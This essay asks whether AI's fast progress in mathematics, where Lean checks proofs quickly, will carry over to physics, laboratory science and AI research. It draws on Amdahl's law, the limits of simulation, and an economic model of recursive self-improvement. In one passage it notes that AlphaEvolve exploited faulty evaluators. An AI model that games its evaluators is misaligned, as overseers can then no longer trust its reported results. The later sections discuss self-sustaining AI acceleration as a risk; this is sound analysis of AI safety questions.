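Most of the money spent on the atomic bomb went into plants for producing uranium and plutonium, and better mathematics would have done little to speed up their construction. Yet some people thought the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had implications for all of science. Omni's *AI-chefen* reports that Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, saw the proof as a sign that superintelligence was near. Wang wrote that many physicists would call the bomb simple homework by comparison.

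The argument that other sciences will follow mathematics has three premises:

1. Mathematics has sped up sharply.
2. It sped up because reasoning was its scarce input and AI made reasoning cheap.
3. Reasoning is also the scarce input in other sciences.

The evidence for the speed-up is strong. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved with AI since September 2026. Selective reporting by the companies can't explain why so many problems that experts had failed to solve for decades were solved within three months.

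### Why mathematics sped up

Reasoning seems to have been scarce in work on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and nobody had been waiting for a new instrument or measurement. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof uses many ideas people had "toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

However, mathematics already had an easy way to reject bad reasoning. Zador compares Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis with that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching possible moves far more deeply than a person could. Such a search works only if the program can quickly discard moves that lead nowhere. In the blog post *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, the neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026) assumes that Claude tried a vast number of strategies that failed.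 Anthropic hasn't released the full logs, but failed attempts would have done no harm, because Lean rejects false proofs.

Suppose that one idea in 10,000 works. If a computer can test each idea in a minute, testing them all takes about a week on one machine. If each test is a month-long experiment, testing them one after another takes over 800 years, and a thousand laboratories working in parallel would still need ten months. Coming up with the ideas takes the same effort in both cases. So quick reasoning probably led to rapid progress in mathematics partly because checking was quick too, and the argument applies best to other fields where checking is quick.

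### Evidence from theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists need little equipment, but they don't normally check their work with a proof assistant. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected 50 problems that other physicists had solved but never published, so that no AI model could have memorised the answers. Each would take a leading specialist about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the best models solved about 60% in a preliminary test in September, and that GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90% of the full set.

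The organisers then showed Astra the official solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the solutions. *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article from the Chinese popular-science outlet 果壳, reports that Astra had found subtle errors in several of them and that its score rose to 49 out of 50.

The skill therefore extends beyond formal proof, at least to calculations with a definite answer. Raju thinks AI has little room left to improve on problems of this kind. The next step would be open research questions, but these can't test AI in the same way because nobody knows the answers. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports an early attempt in which an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This failure is weak evidence that AI can't solve the problem, since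 OpenAI used over 300 times as many tokens on the Navier–Stokes equations.

Even a successful attempt might not settle the question, because physicists lack data here, just as Amodei said they do in particle physics. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist, points out that people have already built sophisticated theories of quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them.

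### What a laboratory science lacks

The table compares mathematics with a typical laboratory science and with AI research, which lies between them.

| | Pure mathematics | AI research | Laboratory science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a result | A proof assistant gives a verdict, often within minutes | Benchmark scores, which can mislead | Repeated measurements, which never give certainty |
| Stating the problem | Completely, in text | Mostly in text and code, though "more capable" is hard to define | Partly in text, with relevant facts still unknown |
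| Running an experiment | Computing, often cheap | Computing, often expensive | Materials, organisms, equipment and waiting |
| Learning from the record | Published proofs contain their own evidence | Papers and code, with much kept secret by companies | Papers report data but leave out many failures and much practical skill |

A problem in number theory may take only a few lines to state, and those lines together with the axioms determine the answer. But if a drug fails in some patients, the reason may be a gene that nobody has studied, and thinking harder about the published papers may not reveal it. A model can also check a proof by reading it, but it can't observe the experiment that a laboratory paper describes.

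Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit quickly from the progress in mathematics, but writes that a lack of proofs almost never holds back the biological and social sciences. This is a good reason not to expect much from better theorems alone in those fields. A shortage of good reasoning could still slow biology, because biologists reason when they choose their next experiment, and an AI system that chose better might need fewer experiments.

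Amdahl's law shows how much this could matter. Imagine two fields in which a typical project takes ten years. Experiments take up 10% of the time in one field and 80% in the other. The rest is reasoning, which AI makes 100 times faster.

| | 10% experiment | 80% experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 years | 10 years |
| Reasoning 100 times faster | 1.09 years | 8.02 years |
| Reasoning 100 times faster and half as many experiments | 0.59 years | 4.02 years |

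Making reasoning 100 times faster, with no other change, makes the first field about nine times as fast but saves the second only two years out of ten. It would save even less if researchers already do much of their thinking while they wait for results. In the second field, making reasoning a million times faster would save only about another week, while halving the number of experiments would save four years. Reasoning well enough to need fewer experiments therefore matters far more there than reasoning faster. But some experiments have no substitute, such as a ten-year study of how people age.

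### Why a simulation can be wrong about nature

Scientists can also replace some experiments with simulations, but these are less direct than computer experiments in number theory. A program that finds that 10 is 3 + 7 works with the numbers themselves, whereas a simulation of a cell or a storm calculates what follows from certain equations and measurements, either of which may be wrong.

Rigorous numerics can't remove this kind of error, because it only guarantees that a computer has handled the equations correctly. Tucker's theorem, for example, is about Lorenz's equations and proves nothing about the weather. The Navier–Stokes equations describe real fluids far better, but they leave out molecules. The vortex in OpenAI's solution shrinks without limit, so in real water it would eventually be narrower than a molecule, and the equations would no longer apply.

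Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 arcseconds per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. A perfect simulation based on Newton's theory would have had the same error. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy, and it also predicted that the Sun bends starlight by twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggests. Each figure for starlight follows from its own theory, so astronomers had to observe the solar eclipse of 1919 to find out which was right. Science 2.0 notes that the starlight prediction was stronger evidence for general relativity than the explanation of Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about that discrepancy for decades.

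Simulation works best when the equations have already passed many tests under similar conditions. An engineer can compare a thousand wing designs on a computer and build only the best few. Programs that learn from data also depend on experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from shapes that laboratories had measured over decades.

An AI search can also amplify the errors in a simulation, much as AlphaEvolve exploited faulty evaluators. A program that uses a simulation to search for strong new materials could favour those whose strength the simulation overestimates, and an engineer would have to make and test the material to discover the error.

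### AI research as the middle case

AI researchers run their experiments by training and testing models. They don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they need a lot of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% went into experiments.

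Small models are cheaper to experiment on, but they can mislead in much the same way as a simulation. One estimate is that better algorithms made initial training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and about 2.5 times for the largest. So a researcher who tests an idea only on a small model may discard something that would have helped a large one.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress in AI could keep accelerating without any increase in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and follow a loop with three steps:

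- Each extra point on the index raises the effective amount of research by some percentage, which is the least certain part of the calculation.
- More research leads to more efficient algorithms. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more research eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient.
- Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points.

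At that rate, raising the index by one point takes an efficiency gain of about 15%. If each point increases research by at least 15%, it leads to at least one more point, and the acceleration can sustain itself.

To see how close AI research is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff had reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. If AI gave no benefit at the start of this period and a fourfold benefit at the end, productivity grew by 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At that rate, each point gained would lead to only a little over half of another point.

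They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but appears to be strengthening. The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because their own work is only one input to research. But an average over the whole period can hide a recent rise. Two of the paper's authors call these estimates very loose in a July note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI, which doesn't rule out a smaller one.

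The time each round of improvement takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can grow towards infinity in a finite time only if the time each round takes rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation of models is twice as capable as the last. If every generation takes six months, growth is exponential. To reach infinity within a year, the generations would have to take six months, then three, then six weeks, and so on. AI can speed up coding, but researchers still have to wait for large models to train.

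### Two readings of the Riemann proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, regards the Riemann proof as a sign of danger. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that the methods behind it should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but the same process might reach that level. He also thinks this result is harder to dismiss than earlier ones, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. The famous problems AI solved earlier might just have happened to be easy for it.

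Understanding AI also describes the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI models might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes a position in between. Snider expects similar leaps in AI research soon, but notes that AI could do superhuman research before it could act independently in the wider world, even though companies were training their models for both.

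These views agree on a lot, since Yudkowsky's claim is also limited to things people can test. Both predict more theorems and better code, so a solution to another Millennium problem would hardly help to choose between them. Slow progress in biology wouldn't decide between them either, because a field that is 80% experiment would stay slow even if the reasoning were perfect.

A better test would give an AI system and a team of specialists the same question, the same laboratory and the same limit of, say, 100 experiments. If the AI system regularly needed 20 experiments and the specialists 80, its skill would clearly extend beyond abstract fields. If both needed 80, faster reasoning would save little time.

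Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials in AI research to measure how much more productive researchers become when they use a more capable model. If each extra point on the index increased their productivity by well over 15%, the case for Yudkowsky's worry about AI improving itself would be much stronger, even if laboratory sciences had barely sped up.
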